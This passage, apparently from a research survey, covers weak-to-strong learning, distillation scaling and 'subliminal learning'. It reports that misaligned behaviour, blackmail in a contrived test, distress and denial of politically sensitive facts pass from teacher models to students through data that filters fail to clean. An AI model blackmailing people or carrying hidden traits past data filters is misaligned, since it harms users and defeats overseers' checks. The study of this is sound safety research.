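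Their simplest model has no hidden units. The truth is a weight vector $\beta^*$ with $p$ components, and an input $x$ has the correct output $x\cdot\beta^*$. The supervisor has learned an imperfect vector $\beta_T$ from noisy data. It labels $m$ fresh inputs, without further noise, and the student takes the shortest weight vector that fits all of these labels. As with Behrens and Zdeborová's linear students, the result is

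$$\beta_S=P\beta_T,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the $m$ inputs. Once $m$ reaches $p$, the inputs span the whole space and the student is an exact copy of the supervisor. With fewer labels, it loses part of the supervisor's vector, and this helps if the lost part consists mainly of error.

The calculation is short when the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, with variance one. The student's error vector splits into two perpendicular pieces,

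$$\beta_S-\beta^*=P(\beta_T-\beta^*)-(I-P)\beta^*.$$

The first piece is the supervisor's error that survives the projection, and the second is the truth that the projection removes. A projection onto $m$ random directions keeps a share $m/p$ of any vector's squared length on average, so the student's expected error is

$$\frac mp\,|\beta_T-\beta^*|^2+\Big(1-\frac mp\Big)|\beta^*|^2 .$$

Subtracting this from the supervisor's error gives the student's gain:

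$$\Big(1-\frac mp\Big)\Big(|\beta_T-\beta^*|^2-|\beta^*|^2\Big).$$

The gain is positive only if the supervisor's error is larger than the truth, and in that case a model that always outputs zero would also beat the supervisor. This holds whether the truth and the error lie in the same direction or in different ones, because a random projection shrinks both alike. Zeinalpour and Najafi state that isotropic inputs never give a gain in this model, which is true for any supervisor better than a constant zero.

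### How uneven inputs separate truth from error

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and then the projection no longer treats all directions alike. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot takes up more of the space that they span, so the student keeps more of the supervisor's weight there. If the variance in direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$, the student keeps on average a share close to

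$$r_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that}\quad\sum_i r_i=m .$$

For many inputs and labels, Zeinalpour and Najafi's formula for the student's error can be written as

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\Big[e_i^2-2(1-r_i)(b_i+e_i)e_i+\frac{(1-r_i)^2}{1-\gamma}(b_i+e_i)^2\Big],\qquad \gamma=\frac1m\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $b_i$ is the truth's weight in direction $i$ and $e_i$ is the supervisor's error there. With equal variances it reduces to the isotropic result.

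One example has 10,000 weights and inputs with variance 1 in 100 directions and 0.001 in the other 9,900. The truth lies entirely in the 100 strong directions and contributes a variance of 1 to the output. The supervisor is exactly right in those directions, but has random errors in the weak ones that add up to 0.2. The table compares a student in this example with one that has isotropic inputs and the same sizes of truth and error.

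| Labels | Student's error, uneven inputs | Student's error, isotropic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.992 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.984 |
| 500 | 0.054 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| 6,000 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 labels, the student keeps about 99 per cent of the supervisor's weight in each strong direction and 9 per cent in each weak one, and its error is less than a fifth of the supervisor's. With 100 labels or fewer, it has not learned enough of the truth, and with 10,000 it has learned all of the supervisor's error. The gain depends on the truth lying in the strong directions and the supervisor's error in the weak ones. If the two were swapped, a student with 1,000 labels would have an error of about 1.2, which is worse than always answering zero.

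In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, the placement of the truth and the error follows from the assumptions instead of being chosen by hand. The variances fall as a power law, $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$, and the truth has random weights of the same typical size in every direction, so its contribution to the output also falls as $i^{-\alpha}$. The supervisor learns from $n<p$ noisy labels, and the noise adds nearly equal error in every direction the supervisor has learned well. In directions with low enough variance, the noise can therefore outweigh the truth, and the student keeps less of those directions.

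If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2 and the number of labels is any fixed fraction of $p$, the student has a gain in the limit of large $p$. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, the fraction must exceed a critical value for the student to have a gain. If the number of labels is instead fixed, its fraction of $p$ vanishes as $p$ grows, and the student may never have a gain. In simulations with 400 weights and supervisors trained on 200 examples, the ranges were close to the predictions.

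| Spectrum exponent $\alpha$ | Noise variance | Predicted numbers of labels with a gain | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above 15 | above 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | all below 400 | all below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above 34 | above 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | below 4, and above 28 | below 3, and above 29 |

In all four cases, the upper end of the range is $p$. The gain shrinks gradually as the number of labels approaches 400, so copying begins well before it is complete.

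A student that is more capable than its supervisor can have a gain in a narrower range of label counts. Zeinalpour and Najafi gave each network its own random linear features and trained only the output weights. Their formulas predict a gain for about 45 to 143 labels, and again above about 649, when 20 of 400 inputs carry the signal, the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320. In the upper range, the student's 320 features, rather than the number of labels, prevent it from copying the supervisor, so more labels do no harm. A student with more than 400 features is not limited in this way and copies the supervisor exactly once it has more than 400 labels. In this model, the student needs more features than the supervisor to have any gain, but extra features alone do not guarantee one.

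### Regularization and early stopping

A student can also reduce its error by shrinking its weights. Suppose that the truth contributes 1 to the output variance, the supervisor's independent error contributes 0.2, and the inputs are isotropic. A student that multiplies the supervisor's weights by $r$ has an error of $(1-r)^2+0.2r^2$. The best choice is $r=1/1.2\approx0.83$, which lowers the error from 0.2 to 0.167. Weight decay on a large enough set of labels shrinks the weights slightly in every direction. The random projection could not achieve this reduction because it removes some directions completely.

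This works because the supervisor's regularization shrank its weights too little. Moniri and Hassani, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that a student can also beat a supervisor that has the right amount of regularization or too much, if pretraining has given the student features better suited to the task. When the student's features were not much better, it could not beat a well-regularized supervisor.

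Early stopping has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns some parts of a function before others. Medvedev and colleagues showed in 2025 that it lets a wide network with random, frozen hidden units beat a narrower supervisor of the same kind. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large the improvement can be. Their supervisor finds the best output weights for its random ReLU units, so its only limitation is its width. The infinitely wide student starts from zero and after training time $t$ computes

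$$f_S(x)=\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\,c_i\,e_i(x),$$

where the $e_i$ are fixed functions that the student learns separately, $c_i$ is the amount of each in the supervisor's output, and $\psi_i$ is the speed at which the student learns it. As $t$ grows, every bracket tends to one and the student becomes a copy of the supervisor.

Suppose that the truth is one of these functions, scaled to have squared size 1, and that the supervisor's error is $q$. Because the supervisor is the best fit available to it, its output consists of $1-q$ times the truth plus a spurious remainder of squared size $q(1-q)$. The shortfall in the first part contributes $q^2$ to the error, and

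$$q^2+q(1-q)=q .$$

A student that has learned the first part but none of the remainder has an error of $q^2$. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.01. Early stopping can't reduce it further because it doesn't restore the 10 per cent of the truth's amplitude that is missing from the labels. Oliveira and Paquette found the same lower limit for any target and any activation function.

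They also showed when the student can come close to this floor. For inputs with $d$ components, the student learns a target that behaves like a polynomial of degree $k$ after a time of order $d^{k+1}$. This excludes odd degrees above 1, which ReLU cannot represent. Most of the supervisor's spurious output has a higher degree, near the limit of what its width can represent, so the student learns it later. If the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has about $d^3$ units, the supervisor's error is of order $1/d$, and stopping training at the right time reduces the student's error to order $1/d^2$.

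Truths that mix several degrees are harder. If the truth includes a small part of degree 4, the student may not finish learning the truth until it has begun to copy the supervisor's errors, and then the improvement is smaller than quadratic. If the supervisor has too few units to represent the degree-4 part, early stopping can at best reduce the error by a constant factor, because it can remove errors the supervisor added but can't supply the part the supervisor never learned. Oliveira and Paquette derived these results from large-network formulas that they assume carry over to the actual ReLU networks, and simulations with up to 28 input components agreed well with them.

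### Learning what the supervisor cannot represent

A student with trainable hidden units can go further. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies inputs made of three patches, two with signals that indicate the class and one with noise. An easy signal always has the same sign for a given class. A hard signal may appear with either sign, so its effect averages out for a linear supervisor, which has to guess on inputs with only hard signals. But when an input has one signal of each kind, the supervisor uses the easy one to answer correctly. A ReLU student can learn the hard signal from these correctly labelled examples and then use it where the supervisor would guess.

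In one set of experiments, 30 per cent of the inputs had only hard signals. The supervisor was right on 85 per cent of all inputs, as expected if it guesses on that 30 per cent. When trained on 75 of the supervisor's labels, the student did no better than the supervisor on new inputs. When trained on 2,000, it fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but it did not recover the supervisor's function and still outperformed it. The student had used the noise patches to memorize the wrong labels, which hardly affected its answers on new inputs.

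With 20,000 labels, the student learned the signals faster than it memorized the labels. It became almost perfect on new inputs while it still disagreed with many of the supervisor's wrong labels. With further training, it fit those wrong labels too, and its accuracy on new inputs fell. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs when labels are abundant, but explained the later decline only informally.

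A similar pattern appeared on modified pictures of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the rise and fall in the student's advantage is only suggestive.

### More labels in larger language models

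Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested distillation over a much larger range. Their language models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the teacher could be smaller or larger than the student. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula of the form

$$L_S=L_T+(\text{a term that shrinks as the student's size and data grow}),$$

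where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. It predicted losses to within about 1 per cent. A sufficiently large student with unlimited data ends at the teacher's loss, in agreement with the simple models. The extra term is always positive, so the formula leaves no room for a student that beats its teacher. Some students did so anyway. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a further finding from the same study, that beyond a certain point more teacher-labelled data made students overfit to the teacher and drove this advantage toward zero, even when the student was much more capable.

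The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher produced a better student up to a point, after which the student found it increasingly hard to match the teacher's probabilities and the student's loss rose. With enough data, ordinary training on text did at least as well as distillation, because real text does not limit the student to what a teacher has learned.

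These experiments support the claim that a student's advantage ends as its labels accumulate, but they do not establish why. In the linear models, copying becomes exact when there are as many labels as weights. Language models have no equally simple threshold, and Burns and colleagues' students began to copy mistakes within a single pass through the data.

### What this implies for hidden units

Most of these models provide little evidence about specialization because their hidden units do not learn. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's random-feature model, a student with enough features and labels computes exactly the supervisor's function, but it does not recover the supervisor's structure because the two networks' random features are independent. Oliveira and Paquette's student also learns its supervisor's function while its hidden units keep their random starting weights, so a student can copy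 its supervisor's mistakes without copying its internals.

Oh and colleagues' student comes closer to specialization. A unit that starts with a slight overlap with a hard signal learns that signal if the overlap is positive and its opposite if the overlap is negative. Small initial differences similarly decide which teacher unit a student unit will match in a committee machine. But the linear supervisor has no hidden units to recover. The student surpasses it because the student's units specialize to features of the data.

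We can only infer what would happen if the supervisor had hidden units of its own. Suppose its strong units are correct and its mistakes come from spurious units with output weights a fifth as large. By Nguyen and Barbier's threshold, an ideal student needs about 25 times as many labels to recover the spurious units as the correct ones. With a number of labels between those two thresholds, it could recover the correct units and leave out the mistakes, just as the linear student keeps the strong directions and loses the weak ones. If the supervisor's strongest unit were faulty, the student would learn that mistake first.

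The symmetric plateau might also filter out some of the supervisor's mistakes, because a student on it would not yet have copied those that depend on differences between the supervisor's units. It would also miss any part of the truth that depends on those differences. The jump to matching the teacher that Behrens and Zdeborová saw with soft labels would therefore help or harm such a student, depending on whether the supervisor's individual units were right.

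An experiment with three networks of the same kind could distinguish these cases. The first would define the truth, the second would learn from the first's noisy labels, and the third would learn only from the second, its supervisor. The experiment would measure the third network's overlaps with the units of the other two as the number of labels grows, to see whether it matches the true units before it matches the supervisor's faulty versions of them. The linear models suggest that it could, but they have no such overlaps to measure.

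## Traits that pass to a student through data that do not show them

The weak-to-strong students copied mistakes in their supervisor's labels. A language model can also acquire a trait of its teacher from text that shows no sign of it. A trait here is a measurable behavioural tendency, such as naming owls as a favourite animal. Behrens and Zdeborová's students recovered memorized answers they had never seen, but they learned from full soft labels, whereas a student can acquire a trait from just a list of numbers written by the teacher.

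Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, that told it to love owls. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

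Particle News' digest *Nature study finds subliminal learning lets LLMs inherit hidden traits* reports that students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent for controls. The controls included the original model and a student fine-tuned on numbers that the model had written without the owl prompt. The second control shows that training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

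Harmful traits also passed to students. Training one teacher to write insecure code had made it misaligned in other ways. Its students gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate for controls, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

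Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading examples and asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit traits to each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint. The signal therefore seems to depend on details of a particular model.

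### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and its teacher start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A first-order version of the proof takes only a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that training has moved the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0+\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For squared error, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

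$$\delta=\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,|J\Delta|^2\ge 0.$$

The student moves toward the teacher unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the output for $x$. The inputs affect this movement only through $J$, so even random noise can be used as inputs.

The same step improves the student at the teacher's own task. If the teacher took one small step on a loss $L$, then $\Delta=-\eta_T\nabla L$, and the student's step changes that loss by

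$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,|J\Delta|^2\le 0.$$

For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit that computes $wx$ and two outputs, a class output $wx$ and a spare output $vwx$, where $v$ is fixed. The teacher starts with $w=v=1$, and training on the class output raises $w$ to 1.2. A student with the same start that learns only from the spare output also has to raise $w$ to 1.2, so its class output becomes correct too. A student that starts with $v=-1$ can match the spare output just as exactly, but only by moving $w$ to $-1.2$, which gives its class output the wrong sign.

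Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without seeing any digits or the teacher's class scores. It saw only the teacher's values on extra outputs that have no meaning. Kitkana and Arora repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using three extra outputs and images of random noise. The students' accuracy on real digits averaged 55 per cent and ranged from 26 to 76 per cent across runs, while guessing would give about 10 per cent.

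The theorem covers only one step, so Kitkana and Arora checked whether later steps also helped. On 78 per cent of the steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also improved digit classification to first order. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but this slight alignment was enough for the student to learn to classify digits. When they removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. We therefore can't tell from low error on the training outputs whether the student has acquired the trait.

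Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the transfer through the hidden layers that the class scores and the extra outputs share. In their analysis, having too few extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's change can pass to the student. Noise works better than structured images because it activates the hidden layers in more varied ways. Their experiments confirmed that the transfer requires the teacher and student to share an initialization.

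### No symmetry to break

A student that starts from its teacher's initial weights avoids the symmetric plateau, the main obstacle to specialization, because each student unit is already paired with the teacher unit that started from the same weights. Suppose each unit has 784 random input weights and training shifts each teacher vector at right angles to its original direction by 30 per cent of its length. With all vectors scaled to length one, a student unit then has an overlap of 0.96 with its counterpart and typically about 0.04, positive or negative, with any other teacher unit.

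This comparison is an inference from the two theories. Measuring the units' overlaps during training would test it directly. Pairing also does not guarantee recovery. Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers agreed with their teacher no more often when they started from the teacher's initial weights. Their teacher had trained at length from random weights, whereas the theorem assumes a teacher that has moved only a little from its initial weights. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that moves further gives a clearer signal at first, but training may stably recover a smaller share of the change.

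The owl experiment also differs in that its teacher was prompted, so the teacher has exactly the same weights as the untrained student. $\Delta$ is therefore zero, and the student has no new weights to recover. The student has to reproduce the effect of the prompt by changing its own weights. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning.

### The dispute over the cause in language models

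*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) points out that transfer is unsurprising when a student is trained on all of the teacher's next-token probabilities, but harder to explain when it is trained only on sampled tokens. In 2026 several groups proposed explanations that seemed incompatible, partly because they trained their students differently.

Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and $\alpha$ scales its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for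 cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The trait also depended on context. After fine-tuning with Qwen's default system prompt, one set of students named wolves in 50 per cent of answers with that prompt and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Switching on the learned corrections only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

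The link to low rank depended on the learning rate and the amount of data. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reproduced the rise and fall at Nief and colleagues' learning rate. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait from 10,000 examples, but high ranks and full fine-tuning still did not. With 250,000 examples, every rank transferred it, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples.

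Forty passes through 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through 25,800, so repetition was a poor substitute for new data. Feng suggests that the signal sits in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers, and that repeating the data adds no new positions of this kind. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the word appeared in sampled answers, so a test that only samples answers can miss a trait. Low-rank training thus makes the effect easier to produce with little data, but does not cause it. Feng's experiments do not contradict the separate finding that the effect depends on context.

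In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by training all its weights with plain gradient descent. They also tested students that differed from their teachers in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The controls were students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before it acquired the preference.

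| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

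In every row, far more students beat all the controls than chance would explain, so none of these shared properties is necessary. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient under certain conditions, not that it is necessary. But the typical gain between different models was small, which explains why Cloud and colleagues, with fewer runs, found no reliable transfer between unrelated models. For Pythia, the strongest cases often needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text.

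Part of the signal in these small models came from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40 to 92 per cent of the same-model effect, while OLMo students kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

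With soft labels, traits passed between different Pythia models about as readily as within one model. However, those labels included probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the effect, and nearly eliminated it when Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M. Much of this transfer therefore came from labels that showed the trait, although the text contained no animals.

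A third explanation is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that the owl-style prompts caused in the teacher's activations, and found that training shifted students' activations in nearly the same direction. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, the ones that students learned to prefer were, with few exceptions, the ones whose vectors changed the model's stated favourite.

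This account fits the low-rank results, because adding one vector is a change simple enough for a low-rank correction to make. At ranks below 64, Nief and colleagues could recover most of the trait from the single strongest direction in the correction. But Blank and colleagues also concluded that language models need an adaptive optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately, and Tang and colleagues contradicted this by succeeding with plain gradient descent. In their models, how strongly the vector steered also stopped predicting transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

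Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found only half of this pattern in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave a teacher its trait by adding a steering vector, the student copied the vector. When they used a prompt, the student acquired the trait but its activations did not shift toward the vector. However, they built their vector from requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the teacher's prompt caused on number tasks. A student could copy that shift without resembling Hadley and Gultepe's vector. This difference would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, so the disagreement is only partly resolved.

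Steering also seems too simple to explain every case. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to approximate an arbitrary function that maps four integers to four others. No system prompt the researchers tried matched the students, even with 128 worked examples. Every prompt did worse than always guessing the average. The students had apparently gained an ability that a prompt could not bring out.

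Sometimes the data contain a trait that the student fails to learn. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that best predicted a teacher's numbers. Eighteen of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the teacher's preferred animal. The method also worked on data from which students had learned no preference, and some of those students learned it after the researchers changed the training method. As in the hard phase of the committee machines, the data can determine the answer even when ordinary training does not find it.

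### Inherited traits in Gemini

Filtering also fails in settings closer to commercial training. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant behaviours of its Gemini models were already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often does not work.

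The team studied three traits in Gemini: expressing distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's dataset, and varied which model had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared when other models had. Distress fell when the prompts changed, whichever model had answered them.

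The team then singled out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with another model's removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. The student still generalized from Gemini's remaining answers, without the examples of different behavior that the replacements provided.

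The researchers took this as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, but the effects they measured between different models were usually small. Transfer through ordinary answers is also easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because answers can contain mild forms of a trait that a filter misses.

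Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeated the tests with openly available models from different families. The students learned from a teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts.

| Trait | Teacher's rate | Student | Student's rate before | Student's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying facts that are politically sensitive in China | Qwen3.5-9B, 44% | Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 35%, after filtering |
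| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Nemotron 3 Super | 5% | 26% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | not reported | 0–1% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The Llama student often produced gibberish in the blackmail scenario, so its failure to blackmail is weak evidence that the trait did not transfer. The Qwen student did engage with the scenario and still didn't blackmail, and it is unclear why. In the Nemotron student, deleting the role-play prompts left the blackmail rate at 26 per cent, while replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's answers cut it to 9 per cent.

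The filter found only four politically sensitive examples among the 20,000, so the student must have learned the political trait from Qwen's other answers. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5 per cent.

Distress also passed from a Gemma teacher to a Qwen student after filtering, though in a much milder form. Stricter filtering, which removed twice as many answers, barely reduced the student's distress. Conmy tested whether the student showed distress because it had come to identify as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as negative.

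### A preference or only a concept

A student that names owls more often may have acquired its teacher's preference for owls, or training may just have made the word "owl" more probable in general. The data often push students toward a group of related ideas. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how much the probabilities of 30 possible answers rose after training. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

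In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether students pick up a teacher's attitude to an animal or only the concept of the animal, by adding teachers that hated it. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers, and students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39 per cent, against 8 per cent for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, though the third did so 60 per cent of the time. For cats, the students had therefore mostly picked up the concept rather than the teacher's attitude.

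With other traits, by contrast, the teacher's attitude clearly affected the students' answers. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent when the teacher hated it. For owls the rates were 9 and 0 per cent. Even so, students of teachers that hated the trait gave it a higher probability than the original model did. Amjith and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preferences used only teachers that favoured the trait, so we cannot tell from a rise in the number of students naming owls whether they acquired a preference for owls or only the concept.

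## Whether imitation transfers a supervisor's objectives

A student that names owls more often has picked up a trait, but not necessarily an objective, meaning a goal that its internal computation selects actions to achieve. Two systems with different objectives can behave alike for a long time, until they face a situation where those objectives favour different actions.

The results on structural recovery suggest an argument that imitation could pass on a supervisor's objective along with its behaviour:

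1. Definite internal structure encodes the supervisor's objective.
2. The imitation data determine that structure.
3. Training finds it.
4. In the student, the copied structure again works as an objective.

If all four premises are true, the student will pursue the supervisor's objective even in situations its training never covered. The committee machine results support only part of this argument. With a suitable teacher and enough data, the labels determine the teacher's units and gradient descent can find them, but a committee machine has no objective for a student to learn.

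### Whether there is an objective to copy

A supervisor can behave as if it pursued a goal without representing one. One delivery robot might compare the expected value of two routes, while another uses a table that lists the best route for each kind of weather. Both could take the same routes in all the weather the table covers, but only the first computes anything we could call an objective. A student that exactly recovered the second robot's structure would therefore copy the table without acquiring an objective.

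*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a more sceptical view, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, and we can only ask how well describing it as having goals predicts its behaviour. Such descriptions are easy to construct. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

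The cause of a teacher's tendency is clearer when researchers create the tendency by adding a steering vector to the teacher's activations, because they know which structure produces it and can remove that structure. So a tendency can have an identifiable structure behind it, at least if the tendency is simple. But that structure may lie outside the weights, as when a teacher is given its objective in a prompt.

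### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. They represent the objective as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and usually assume that the agent seeks the highest expected total. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. A behaviour is optimal exactly when switching to a different action for one step would not raise the expected total in any situation. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition whatever the agent does, so behaviour alone cannot single out one reward.

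More interesting rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that a delivery robot can take the main road, which always leads to an ordinary delivery, or a shortcut. The shortcut leads to an early delivery, except that with probability $q$ it breaks the package. The robot could have either of two rewards:

| Outcome | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
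| Broken package | 0 | 1 |

If a package breaks on the shortcut with probability $q$, the shortcut's expected reward is $1-q$ under reward A and $0.75+0.25q$ under reward B. On a normal day $q$ is 0.2 and both formulas give 0.8, which beats the main road's 0.5, so the robot takes the shortcut with either reward. On an icy day $q$ is 0.8, and the shortcut is worth 0.2 under reward A and 0.95 under reward B. A robot with reward A switches to the main road, while a robot with reward B stays on the shortcut and breaks four packages out of five. A student that saw only normal days could have acquired either reward, however many days it saw.

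Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards each kind of data leaves indistinguishable. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best. The change from reward A to reward B is more serious. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average fixed, so no behaviour in the original environment can reveal it.

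They also proved that if a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any number $L$, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives that action an expected value of $L$ in the new environment. In the example, rewards of $(3.2-L)/3$ for an early delivery and $(4L-0.8)/3$ for a broken package make the shortcut worth 0.8 on normal days and $L$ on icy ones. The proof requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

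Comparisons between outcomes contain information that behaviour lacks. Someone who says an early delivery is better than a broken package has ruled out reward B, even if every day so far has been normal.

A supervisor's objectives are also easier to infer if it sometimes takes the worse action. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability $1/(1+e^{-5(v-0.5)})$, where $v$ is the shortcut's expected reward. On normal days this probability is 82 per cent under both rewards. On a day with $q=0.4$ it is 62 per cent under reward A and 85 per cent under reward B, although the shortcut is still the better choice under both. A robot that always took the better route would behave the same under both rewards until $q$ passed 0.5. As with soft labels, an observer learns more from the full probabilities than from the top choice alone.

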